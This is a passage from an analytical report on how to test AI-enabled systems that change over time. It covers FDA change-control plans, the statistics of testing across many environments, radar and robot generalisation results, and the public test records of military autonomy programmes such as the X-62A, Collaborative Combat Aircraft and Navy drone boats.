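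FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should contain the specific changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. If a change fails to meet the criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps the same overall structure.

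FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. This prevents a series of small losses from going unnoticed. Suppose a scout drone could lose up to 10 percentage points in a comparison and still be acceptable. If it lost 3 points with each update, it would pass every comparison with the version before it, but after four updates it would be 12 points worse than the original.

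Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from chest scans, is an example of such an update. Its first version used only the scan. The second adds a model that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version if any of that information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

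The two versions agreed on 290 patients, and the published totals imply that the new version was correct for eight of the ten on which they differed. The new version detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of those without it, up from 86.6%. These improvements could easily be luck, but the evidence that the update did no serious harm is much stronger. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points on either measure, and the data made a loss of more than about one point unlikely.

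Each version's detection rate was uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, but much of that uncertainty cancelled out in the comparison because both versions read the same scans. Using different patients for each version would have made the comparison much less informative.

However, the same 300 patients had already been used to validate the first version, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing them is not a new independent validation. If developers test many updates on one set of patients, they may gradually select models that suit those patients, even if they never train on the scans. FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will prevent developers from learning too much about reused test data. For the scout drone, adding footage from each trial to the withheld data would reduce this risk.

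The medical approach suits the drone's recognition model better than its route planner, because replayed footage can't test a new route. FDA's plans also generally keep a device within its original use. Allowing the drone to search forests as well as farmland might therefore require a new review, even if the developers had predicted the change.

Few manufacturers have used the plans so far. Of the 168 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research covering 2023 to 2025 that also found most manufacturers did not use them. The European Union is considering similar plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that they would cover only changes a manufacturer can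 anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating changes is often impossible with innovative AI. A military programme responding to an enemy's new camouflage would have the same difficulty, because it could agree in advance how to retrain and test the drone's model but not what the model would have to learn.

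## Does success in one environment predict success in another?

Even if the scout drone's software never changed, testers would have results only from the places where they had flown it. Suppose the platoon flies 60 searches on one training area and the drone succeeds in 48. In service, the trees and weather will be different, and the enemy will hide vehicles differently. If the drone's success rate varies a lot from place to place, those 60 searches are much weaker evidence of how it will perform in service than 60 searches spread across many places would be.

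The main statistical argument for varied small tests is that a dozen short tests can try the drone in a dozen environments, using no more searches than one long test in a single environment.

### Many searches or many environments

Suppose the drone has a fixed true success rate in each environment. Let *M* be the average of these rates across all the environments where soldiers will use it, and *T* their variance, which measures how widely they spread around *M*. Testers pick *m* environments at random, fly *n* searches in each and average the results to estimate *M*. The estimate can be wrong because they happened to pick easy or hard environments, or because they had good or bad luck in the searches. Its variance combines both:

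1. In an environment with a true rate of *p*, one search has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Averaging *n* independent searches divides this by *n*.
2. Since *p* differs between environments, testers need the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is the average of *p* minus the average of *p*². The first is *M* and the second is *M*² + *T*, so the difference is *M*(1 − *M*) − *T*.
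3. The choice of environment adds *T*. The result from one environment therefore has a variance of *T* + (*M*(1 − *M*) − *T*)/*n*.
4. Averaging *m* independently chosen environments divides everything by *m*, which gives

variance = *T*/*m* + (*M*(1 − *M*) − *T*)/(*mn*).

The second term depends on the total number of searches, *mn*. The first term depends only on the number of environments, so more searches in the same environments can't reduce it.

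For the scout drone, let *M* be 0.8 and the standard deviation between environments 0.15, so that *T* is 0.15², or 0.0225. With 60 searches in all, the second term is (0.16 − 0.0225)/60, or about 0.0023, however testers divide them. The square root of the total variance is the standard error, roughly the typical size of the mistake in the estimate:

| Environments | Searches in each | *T*/*m* | Standard error |
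|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.0225 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.0113 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.0038 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.0019 | 0.06 |

Testers who flew all 60 searches in one environment and ignored the differences between environments would calculate a standard error of about 0.05, when the true standard error is three times as large. Flying 6,000 searches there would only reduce the true error to 0.15. Even 250 searches in five environments would give a slightly less precise estimate than 60 searches in twelve.

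(This is the earlier formula for grouped trials in another form. The correlation between searches in the same environment is *T*/(*M*(1 − *M*)), or 0.14, so 60 searches in one environment are worth between six and seven independent ones.)

The formula favours testing in many environments, but not necessarily in many separate tests. One large test that moved among twelve sites would estimate *M* just as well, and every search would use the same frozen version of the system. The advantage of small tests is practical, since they make it cheaper to cover different places and seasons.

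### Faults that occur only in some environments

Suppose the drone's height sensor fails over standing water, and one environment in ten has enough water to cause the failure. If the fault appears whenever testers try such an environment, the chance of finding it in *m* environments is 1 − 0.9ᵐ. That is 10% for one environment, 19% for two and 72% for twelve. Running more searches in the same environments does not raise the chance, because even a thousand searches over dry ground would never reveal the fault.

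An intermittent fault is harder to find. If it spoils only one in five searches at sites with water, running five searches at each of twelve sites gives a 57% chance of at least one such failure. Testers might not recognise that failure, since a drone with an 80% success rate fails one search in five even without the fault. They would need the logs to see that the height readings had gone wrong.

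Twelve environments are also too few to reliably include rare conditions. If a fault affects one environment in 100, the chance that at least one of the twelve is affected is only 11%. This is one reason to limit what a system may do as well as test it.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The environments have to be a fair sample of those where soldiers will use the drone. Twelve army training areas may have similar tracks and fences and no civilians. Results from them could agree closely and make *T* look small, even if the drone would do badly in a real town. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026), a proposal for training and testing robots, suggests one way to reduce this problem. It would test robots with unseen objects, places and tasks, then weight each result by how often that condition appears in a sample of real users' requests. An army could sample requests from platoons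 in the same way, although it can't sample requests from a future war.

Each new site also has a fixed cost. If opening a site costs as much as *F* searches, the most precise estimate for the money comes from flying about

√(*F* × (*M*(1 − *M*) − *T*)/*T*)

searches at each. For the scout drone, that is about five searches if a new site costs as much as four, and about 16 if it costs as much as 40. A small drone that travels in a soldier's pack should therefore visit many places briefly, while a system that needs a large range and a crew should stay longer at fewer.

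The fixed costs can be large. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used airborne radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They had to hire vehicles and sites, apply for airspace and wait for suitable weather. Eight people spent six months collecting the images, and 16 more spent about four months labelling and checking them. Test facilities can also be scarce. Freeman and Kerr found that US facilities for testing electronic warfare equipment were full all year, which left little room to retest a system after it changed.

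A few searches at a site reveal little about how well the drone performs there. If it succeeds in four searches out of five, its true success rate at that site could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Even if the true rate were 80% at all twelve sites, there would be about an even chance that, through bad luck, the drone would succeed in two or fewer searches out of five at one or more of them. Testers should run more searches at such a site before they tell commanders to avoid places like it.

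For the same reason, twelve short visits give a good estimate of *M* but a poor one of *T*. With five searches at each site, the results would typically differ from *M* by about 22 percentage points, compared with 18 from chance alone if the environments were all equally difficult. Twelve results are barely enough to tell these two cases apart.

Small tests of successive versions are also hard to compare when the environment changes. If version 1 flies only over farmland and version 2 only in a town, testers can't tell whether a drop in performance comes from the update or the town. The year-long schedule described earlier partly avoids this problem, because the platoon repeats a few searches in familiar conditions each time.

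### Radar recognition on unfamiliar ground

In practice, the size of *T* depends on the system and on what changes. Some of the clearest measurements come from recognising vehicles in synthetic aperture radar pictures, which closely resembles the scout drone's task. This type of radar can produce pictures of the ground by day or night and through cloud.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained an image-recognition model on the pictures that Liu and colleagues had collected on sandstone and bare soil. The model identified the correct vehicle type, out of 40, in 96.8% of new pictures from those scenes and 22.8% of pictures from factories, city streets and woodland. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

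Shaya then trained the model on images with the vehicles blanked out. It still named the right vehicle type 75.6% of the time in the original scenes, but only 6.9% of the time in the new ones. The model had evidently learned which patch of ground went with which vehicle. When Shaya trained it with the background blanked out instead, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore been reducing accuracy in new scenes, but it explains only a small part of the drop, because accuracy was still low without it.

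Withheld data have to come from new places as well as being new to the developers. If testers had set aside random pictures from the sandstone and soil, the measured accuracy would still have been about 97%, even though developers would never have seen those pictures.

Suppose half the environments in use resembled the original scenes and the other half resembled the new ones. The standard deviation between environments would be about 0.37, much larger than the 0.15 assumed for the drone. An estimate from 60 searches in one environment would have a standard error of 0.37, compared with 0.11 if the 60 searches were spread over twelve environments.

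Different changes have very different effects. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one widely used model, ConvNeXt, coped well with a change of radar band but not with a change of scene:

| What differed between training and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 96.0% |
| Radar band | 88.4% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) | 83.1% |
| How steeply the radar looked down | 43.1% |
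| Which side of the vehicle faced the radar | 21.1% |
| Scene | 16.5% |

The tests with changed conditions used less training data, so their figures aren't perfectly comparable with the first row. But this can't explain most of the differences, because the test with a new radar band used only about two-fifths as many training pictures as the first test and lost less than 8 points. A programme that tested twelve radar settings over the same field would have varied the conditions a great deal but still missed the change with the largest effect.

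Shaya also measured how accuracy fell as the viewing angle moved away from the training angles, with the number of training pictures held constant. At the training angle, models scored 83% to 89%. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Results from nearby conditions are therefore better evidence than results from distant ones, but distance alone is a rough guide. For models trained at a single angle, accuracy at a 15-degree gap ranged from 42% to 72%, depending on the two angles involved.

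Shaya also found that when most vehicle types had training pictures from the test angle, the model did worse on the few types without them than it did when no type had them. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the missing types was 9.0% instead of 22.4%, because the model mostly labelled them as types it had seen from that angle. If the platoon runs a small test in a new town and brings back footage of vans and lorries but not ambulances, developers who retrain the drone on it could make it worse at recognising ambulances there.

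### Robots whose surroundings change

The scout drone also has to act on what it recognizes. The most detailed public measurements of how well machines do this come from robot arms that handle household objects. These arms don't face an enemy, but researchers can change one condition at a time and repeat the task often.

In *SEAR* (2026), an AI agent wrote programs to control a simulated arm. The programs succeeded in 94.4% of ordinary test tasks, 66.0% when the arm had hardware faults and 47.7% when the scene changed. They located the object again before each movement, which let them correct for a faulty arm, but this stopped working when the camera's position changed.

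A real robot succeeded more often in practice than in the test. During practice, the agent put the objects back itself and rarely created the difficult starting positions that a human operator later set up. A developer's own trials of the scout drone could overstate its success in the same way if the engineers who know the drone also decide where to park the vehicles.

Conditions can also change in the middle of a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested several robot-control models in simulation and altered the scene after each task had begun. Every model's success rate fell. Cosmos-Policy's dropped from 77.4% to 59.3%, with losses of about 5 to 36 points across four kinds of change. A test that keeps the weather and the enemy unchanged throughout the search could miss this weakness even if it covered many sites.

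### Weather, sensors and opponents in military use

Military figures are less complete than the laboratory ones. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, target recognition on Ukrainian drones worked at up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions and at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Comparing a maximum with an average probably exaggerates the effect of combat, but soldiers who planned around the 2-kilometre figure would often get a shorter range.

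An opponent can create a new environment by repainting its vehicles. In June 2026 Russian forces were painting vivid stripes on military vehicles to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys explained in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the vehicles no longer resembled the pictures used in training. Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers had retrained the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The article gives no success rates from before or after the vehicles were painted.

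The statistical argument is also weaker because enemies don't choose environments at random. If the drone succeeds 90% of the time in eleven environments and 20% of the time in the twelfth, its average is 84%, but an enemy who parked every vehicle in the twelfth would reduce its success rate to 20%. Twelve small tests are more likely than one large test to reveal that environment, but testers have to report its result separately from the average.

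In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force target-recognition program that had worked well under its original conditions. After the sensor and viewing angle changed, it was right only about 25% of the time, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. It still reported 90% confidence, so an operator who relied on that figure would have had no warning that its accuracy had fallen.

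Military Times reports that the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from data Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe older models, but they show how much a system's average accuracy can depend on the weather during the test.

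### Newer models transfer better

Recent robots cope with unfamiliar places much better than their predecessors, partly because their training is more varied. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained versions of a household robot on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training examples the same. It then tested them in mock homes that were not in the data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

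This result also depended on training data from other robots and from the web. Versions trained on the same household data without it did much worse. Shaya, by contrast, found no benefit from spreading a fixed number of radar pictures over more viewing angles, though with only four angles there was little variety to add.

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on just 23 hours of human demonstrations, collected in 424 environments. In five new scenes, the model tried to pick up 25 unfamiliar objects ten times each and succeeded in 83% of the 250 attempts. A person marked the point to grasp in those attempts, but the success rate was still 81% when another AI model chose it.

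On a different robot arm, the same model succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 25% for a version of π0.5. The 25% seems low for a model that had done well in unfamiliar homes. In *WLA³* (2026), π0.5 averaged about 66% on six other tasks with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds, after extra training on those tasks. The newer WLA³ model averaged 81.9%. The π0.5 figures differ partly because the tasks, robots and training differed. A buyer told that a model "generalises" therefore needs to know which conditions the testers changed.

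*World Pilot* (2026) compares a new model with three older ones on a real robot arm, using one familiar and two changed versions of each of four tasks. The new model's success rate fell by no more than 20 percentage points in changed conditions, while the others' fell by 25 to 50. In the hardest task, fitting a lid on a container, the new model succeeded in 13 or 14 of 20 attempts under changed conditions, and none of the others succeeded in more than six. Each setting had only 20 attempts, so the researchers treated differences below 10 points as noise. That threshold is too low, because luck could easily produce a difference of 14 points between two such results. The new model's advantage across all twelve settings is stronger evidence than its advantage in any one of them.

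Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model followed instructions much more successfully than the earlier models π0.5 and π0.6, though six rooms are a small sample of the world's homes.

*WildOS* (2026) describes an outdoor robot that moved from off-road terrain to city streets without retraining, and *MAMMOTH* (2026) describes another that could still navigate at night or after losing a sensor. These demonstrations are encouraging, but a few successful routes can't establish a success rate.

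A newer or larger model may still fail in a new environment. Shaya also tried SARATR-X, a model trained on about 180,000 radar images before it was given images of the vehicles. It scored 16.8% in the new scenes and relied on the background even more than the ordinary model.

Varied testing would help less if a newer scout drone performed more consistently across environments. If it still averaged 80%, but its standard deviation between environments was 0.05 instead of 0.15, 60 searches in one environment would have a standard error of 0.07, and 60 searches spread across twelve would have one of 0.05. On an expensive range, that improvement might not justify eleven more sites. But the chance of finding the height-sensor fault would be the same as before, because it depends on how common standing water is.

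### Choosing where to test next

Testers can get more from each visit if they know where trouble is likely. One way to predict this is to list the combinations of conditions that are missing from the training data, such as snow together with low sun. Freeman and Kerr describe software that does this, and report that models' performance varied more on test samples with missing combinations than on samples with combinations the training data covered. A platoon with time for only one more site could choose one with some of the missing combinations.

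Simulation can also help testers rank changes in conditions by difficulty. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used an AI video generator to predict how a robot would perform under several kinds of change. The predictions ranked the changes almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones, so testers could more safely use such a simulator to choose test sites than to decide whether the robot had passed.

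Different teams may also think of different conditions to test. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions compared robot-control models in pairs, without fixing the tasks or surroundings in advance. After more than 600 trials, this method ranked seven models more accurately than conventional testing in a central, standardised setting. Ranking models is easier than measuring one model's success rate, since both members of a pair face the same conditions. But a ranking may be what an army needs when choosing between two drones.

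Testers who want both an average and a list of faults need some sites drawn at random from those where they expect the system to be used, and others chosen because they are likely to cause trouble. They should leave the second group out of the average or give it a suitably small weight.

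## What programmes that tested in small steps found

Several military programmes have tested autonomous systems in small steps, mostly in the air and at sea. Nearly everything public about them comes from official announcements and news reports, which rarely include a full count of trials and failures. The X-62A, an experimental jet, has one of the more detailed records.

### From simulated dogfights to real ones

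The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter modified to imitate other aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, used it to test AI pilots, or "agents", in close-range air combat. DARPA's best agent had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot in August 2020, but only in a simulator.

In December 2022 four developers loaded their agents into the real jet and flew it several times over several days, with a safety pilot on board. Testers varied the starting conditions and used simulated opponents and weapons. They had no major problems but found some differences from the simulator's results, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft first and estimated that skipping this stage saved a year or more.

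By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights. Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, as Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That averages almost 4,800 lines per flight, though changing one line can affect behaviour more than changing a thousand others. The AI agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and eventually fought a crewed F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

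Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit and could switch between agents during a flight. They never had to take over the flying themselves, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). This is encouraging, but 21 flights are a small sample. Even if the software had stayed the same, the true rate of takeovers could have been as high as 13% of flights, by the calculation used earlier for clean test records. Because the software changed so many times, the flights are even weaker evidence about the final version.

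Kohler's announcement also doesn't say how often the AI won, so the flights are better evidence that it could manoeuvre safely under supervision than that it fought well. The Air Force Test Pilot School took part in the flights as a partner in the programme, not as an outside evaluator. The X-62A was a research aircraft, so the programme did not lead to a final operational test.

The Air Force Research Laboratory used the X-62A as a step towards flying an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie. The algorithms went through millions of hours of simulation, ten X-62A flights, trials with the Valkyrie's hardware connected to a simulator, and ground tests. On 25 July 2023 they flew the Valkyrie for three hours, according to the laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie* (2023). This order was sensible because the algorithms had already flown in an aircraft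 with a crew who could intervene. But one successful flight provides almost no evidence of reliability, since by the same calculation it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

### When test pilots switched the autonomy off

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said the dogfighting programme's agents had developed new behaviours in simulation that excited the people working on them. But when the agents flew a real aircraft, many of those behaviours led test pilots to switch off the autonomy and end the test, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

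This is hard to reconcile with the statement that pilots never had to take over. Both accounts could be true if the pilots ended runs they disliked without ever facing an emergency. Wallin may also have been describing early trials, while Kohler announced only that pilots didn't use the safety switch during the dogfights. Neither of them said how many runs ended early, and Wallin was describing the programme from outside.

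If Wallin is right, the pilots were applying requirements that were missing from the simulator. An agent might learn, for example, to win by passing extremely close to its opponent. This is harmless in a simulator, but a pilot in the cockpit has good reason to stop it. Developers could have found such objections cheaply by showing pilots recordings of simulated fights and asking when they would have taken control. They could then have trained the agents to avoid those manoeuvres before putting them in a jet.

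Wallin's 2025 CNAS report on military testing, *Safe and Effective*, recommends placing operators with developers early in a programme. It also recommends that developers make a system's choices easier for operators to understand, because a new tactic can improve performance and still discourage people from using the system. DARPA had already begun to study this problem. Researchers put sensors in the cockpits of L-29 training jets to measure pilots' physical responses for signs of whether they trusted the AI while concentrating on other tasks. These measurements can show whether a pilot is uneasy, but not whether the pilot has good reason to be.

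Early users can also reject useful behaviour. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that an autonomous aircraft's behaviour may be unexpected but correct, and that operators should judge surprises on their merits instead of assuming a malfunction. Test pilots may be especially cautious because their lives depend on the aircraft. Someone directing an uncrewed jet remotely might reasonably accept a manoeuvre that they would stop if they were on board.

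Suppose the scout drone learns to drop behind a hedge so that it can see under netting. In 4 of 12 searches, the soldiers think it is crashing and recall it. It succeeds in 7 of the other 8. Its success rate is 88% if testers exclude the recalled searches and 58% if they count them as failures, but they can't tell from either figure whether dropping behind the hedge would have worked. The testers need to record why the soldiers intervened, then try the manoeuvre again on an empty range. Depending on the result, they might change the drone or the soldiers' training.

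### The Air Force's uncrewed fighters

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is developing uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take instructions from the fighters' pilots. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Each uses flight software for basic flying and separate "mission autonomy" software that determines how to carry out the pilots' instructions.

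The public record is a series of milestones, with no total number of flights:

- In August and October 2025, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A made their respective first flights, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production*.
- By February 2026, mission software from RTX Collins was flying on the YFQ-42A and software from Shield AI on the YFQ-44A, according to ASDNews' *Air Force Validates Open Architecture, Expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft Ecosystem* (2026).
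- On 6 April, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Flights resumed by 21 May, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).
- In June, the Air Force awarded production contracts for both types.
- In July, the YFQ-44A carried out the programme's first live-fire test, as Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*.
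- In September, the jets were due to join their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*.
- In October, the Air Force announced that an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight, as Singsit (2026) reported in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.
- By 1 December, a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay, as Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The target was digital, so the test could show that the aircraft released the missile properly but not that the missile would hit a real aircraft trying to escape.

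The crash investigators found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was newly designed, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The error was in the basic flight software, so the crash provides little information about the mission software that chooses manoeuvres.

General Atomics corrected the autopilot during a six-week pause. It had already built several YFQ-42As, but it could update their software without rebuilding them.

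In early April, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew the rival YFQ-44A several times to work out how to deploy and maintain the jets in a contested area, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. These flights resemble the small user tests that supporters recommend more closely than any other published CCA event.

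The Air Force awarded the production contracts four months ahead of schedule and within six weeks of the YFQ-42A's return to flight. It plans to buy more than 150 of the jets by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It has therefore left most of the orders for later, when it will know more. But it ordered production before the first live-fire test and about a year before it expects to choose the main supplier of mission software.

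Three companies are competing for that role over two six-month phases. Their mission software and the two aircraft types could make six combinations, and good results from one don't guarantee good results from another. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, judged partly by their feedback. This gives companies a strong reason to fix problems that operators report, but it could also discourage effective but unfamiliar tactics, like those the X-62A's test pilots may have rejected.

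The Air Force had published no independent operational test of either aircraft by early December 2026, so the evidence for the repaired autopilot's apparent success comes from the programme's own flights.

### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy's 2025 trials of drone boats went worse. In a July test off California, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, made the boats. Reuters reported the collision in August 2025 after obtaining videos of it.

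Weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

An anonymous person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. If that is right, the trials exposed a kind of fault that engineers can miss when they test components separately. But the test team should also have had a simple way to stop a towed boat from accelerating and to keep other boats away from a stalled one.

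After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. Reuters did not report how engineers had repaired the faults or whether the boats had passed another test. It also did not give the total number of trials, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from its account.

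The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was producing dozens of boats a month. In April 2025 the Navy's programme office had called a successful demonstration of the software used to control BlackSea's vessels "a major step forward". The accidents over the next few months show how little one successful demonstration can establish.

### Falcon Peak and Project Zeus

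US Northern Command's Falcon Peak exercises test commercial equipment for detecting and stopping drones. Falcon Peak 26.2 lasted about a month in September 2026, with events at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and elsewhere along the southern border. The main change from earlier events was that testers used common standards, published earlier in 2026, to compare products tried at different times and places.

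A military task force stored the results in a central archive, and its staff used AI agents to search them. The director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, gave the example of asking for the best $15,000 radar the department had tested in the past ten years, as Vincent (2026) reported in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak*. Ross acknowledged that the answers were only as good as the data. Most of those ten years came before the common standards, so a ranking might compare results that testers measured in different ways.

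Ross expected to make purchasing decisions in "days, not weeks", and confirmed that the task force would buy some equipment because it had agreed with industry to do so. That commitment encourages companies to take part, but it makes it harder to conclude that nothing on offer is good enough. Vincent does not report how many drones were stopped or missed, how many false alarms there were, or whether companies repaired products and returned for another trial.

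Britain's Project Zeus demonstrated a method for testing drones. Over three days in October 2023, ten small and medium-sized firms combined a live range at Radnor in Wales with simulated weather, terrain and satellite-navigation conditions, and showed how live trials could validate the simulated evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Project Zeus* lists several successes, including longer radar and radio sensing ranges, but no measurements or failures. The method may be useful, but the project provides no evidence that frequent testing improves drones.

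### Two readings of a failed test

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the CCA programme, treated the April crash as support for its approach. According to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, he argued that it was better to accept risk during testing than during operations, even if that meant "failing forward". A Pentagon spokesperson similarly described the Navy's trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach" involving operators and companies.

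There are good reasons for this view. Nobody was aboard the YFQ-42A when it crashed, and losing a prototype in the desert is much better than losing several aircraft in a war. The pause was short, and the rival design kept flying. If officials treated every crash as a disgrace, programmes would choose easier tests and learn less.

But if a successful test counts as progress and a crash counts as learning, no result could count against the programme. Helfrich also said the team had "pushed the envelope", which suggests an unusually demanding flight. The public explanation is a miscalculated weight and centre of gravity soon after takeoff. A cheaper ground test might have caught this error, but outsiders can't tell without the full investigation.

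Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, wants testing to continue throughout a system's life but worries that competition with China will lead officials to rush it, so that systems fail on the battlefield instead of in tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives some reason to share this concern. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and fielding began with immature technologies. Some later ended without delivering anything ready to field. Prototypes exist partly to develop immature technology, but GAO objected to doing this within programmes that promised quick delivery. The department agreed to change its policy.

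A failure is better evidence for small tests if a cheaper test would probably have missed it, nobody was in danger, and the repair worked in later trials. By these standards, the CCA crash is moderately good evidence. It hurt nobody, and no public report has described the same fault since, but a ground test might have revealed it. The boat accidents look like weaker evidence. They happened within weeks of each other, apparently had similar causes, and one put a person in the water.

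A count of faults is harder to interpret, because a bad system and a thorough test both produce a long list. Testers can estimate how many faults remain if two teams look for them separately. Suppose one platoon finds 10 faults in the scout drone, another finds 12, and 8 faults appear on both lists. The first platoon found two-thirds of the second's faults. If it also found two-thirds of all the faults, the total is about 15. The platoons have found 14 between them, so about one remains.

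If three faults appear on both lists, the same method gives a total of 10 × 12 / 3, or 40. The platoons have found 19, so about 21 remain. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but both platoons will tend to find the obvious ones, so more than 21 probably remain.

### Why the successes don't prove the method

The public records of the six programmes are very uneven:

| Programme | Published test events | Published failures | Who disclosed them |
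|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A | 21 flights | Pilots ended tests early | An outside researcher |
| XQ-58A | First flight under AI control | None | |
| CCA | Several milestones, no total | One crash | The Air Force and the manufacturer |
| Navy drone boats | No total | Two accidents | Journalists, from unnamed sources |
| Falcon Peak 26.2 | One exercise of about a month | None | |
| Project Zeus | One three-day demonstration | None | |

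Programmes almost certainly had more failures than they announced. It is very unlikely, for example, that every counter-drone product worked perfectly for a month at Falcon Peak. The Navy declined to comment on the boat accidents, and poor test results are easier to keep quiet than a crash that destroys an aircraft.

Selective publicity can make a method look much better than it is. Suppose 20 programmes test in small steps and ten succeed. If the public hears about nine of the successes and three of the failures, the success rate will appear to be 75% (9 of 12) when it is actually 50%.

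Programmes also chose how often to test. A well-funded programme with an uncrewed aircraft can lose a prototype and carry on, so it has good reason to test often. If it succeeds, the cause may be its money or an easier task rather than the frequent testing. A programme in trouble may postpone its tests and so never have a record of frequent testing.

There is also no comparison group. Traditional aircraft programmes also fly prototypes many times before the final operational test, so a traditional programme might have found the YFQ-42A's autopilot fault just as soon. Better evidence for small *operational* tests would be a fault that engineers missed but typical users found in an early trial, and that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until the final test. The test pilots' objections come closest, but test pilots are not typical users.

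The CCA software competition could provide a modest comparison. In the first six-month phase, operators could try some companies' software every month and the others' only at the end. The companies would swap schedules for the second phase, and the same outside team would test all the software after each phase. If monthly trials help, fewer serious faults should remain in the software that operators tried every month. Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but swapping schedules would help separate the effect of frequent testing from differences in the companies' skill.

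## Who runs the tests, and can they stay independent?

The proposed competition between software companies would need an outside team with no stake in who wins. That is easier to arrange for one test a year than for monthly trials. Testers who join a programme early can tell developers what to fix while fixes are cheap, but they then spend months shaping a product they will later have to judge.

### How testers come to share the developer's stake

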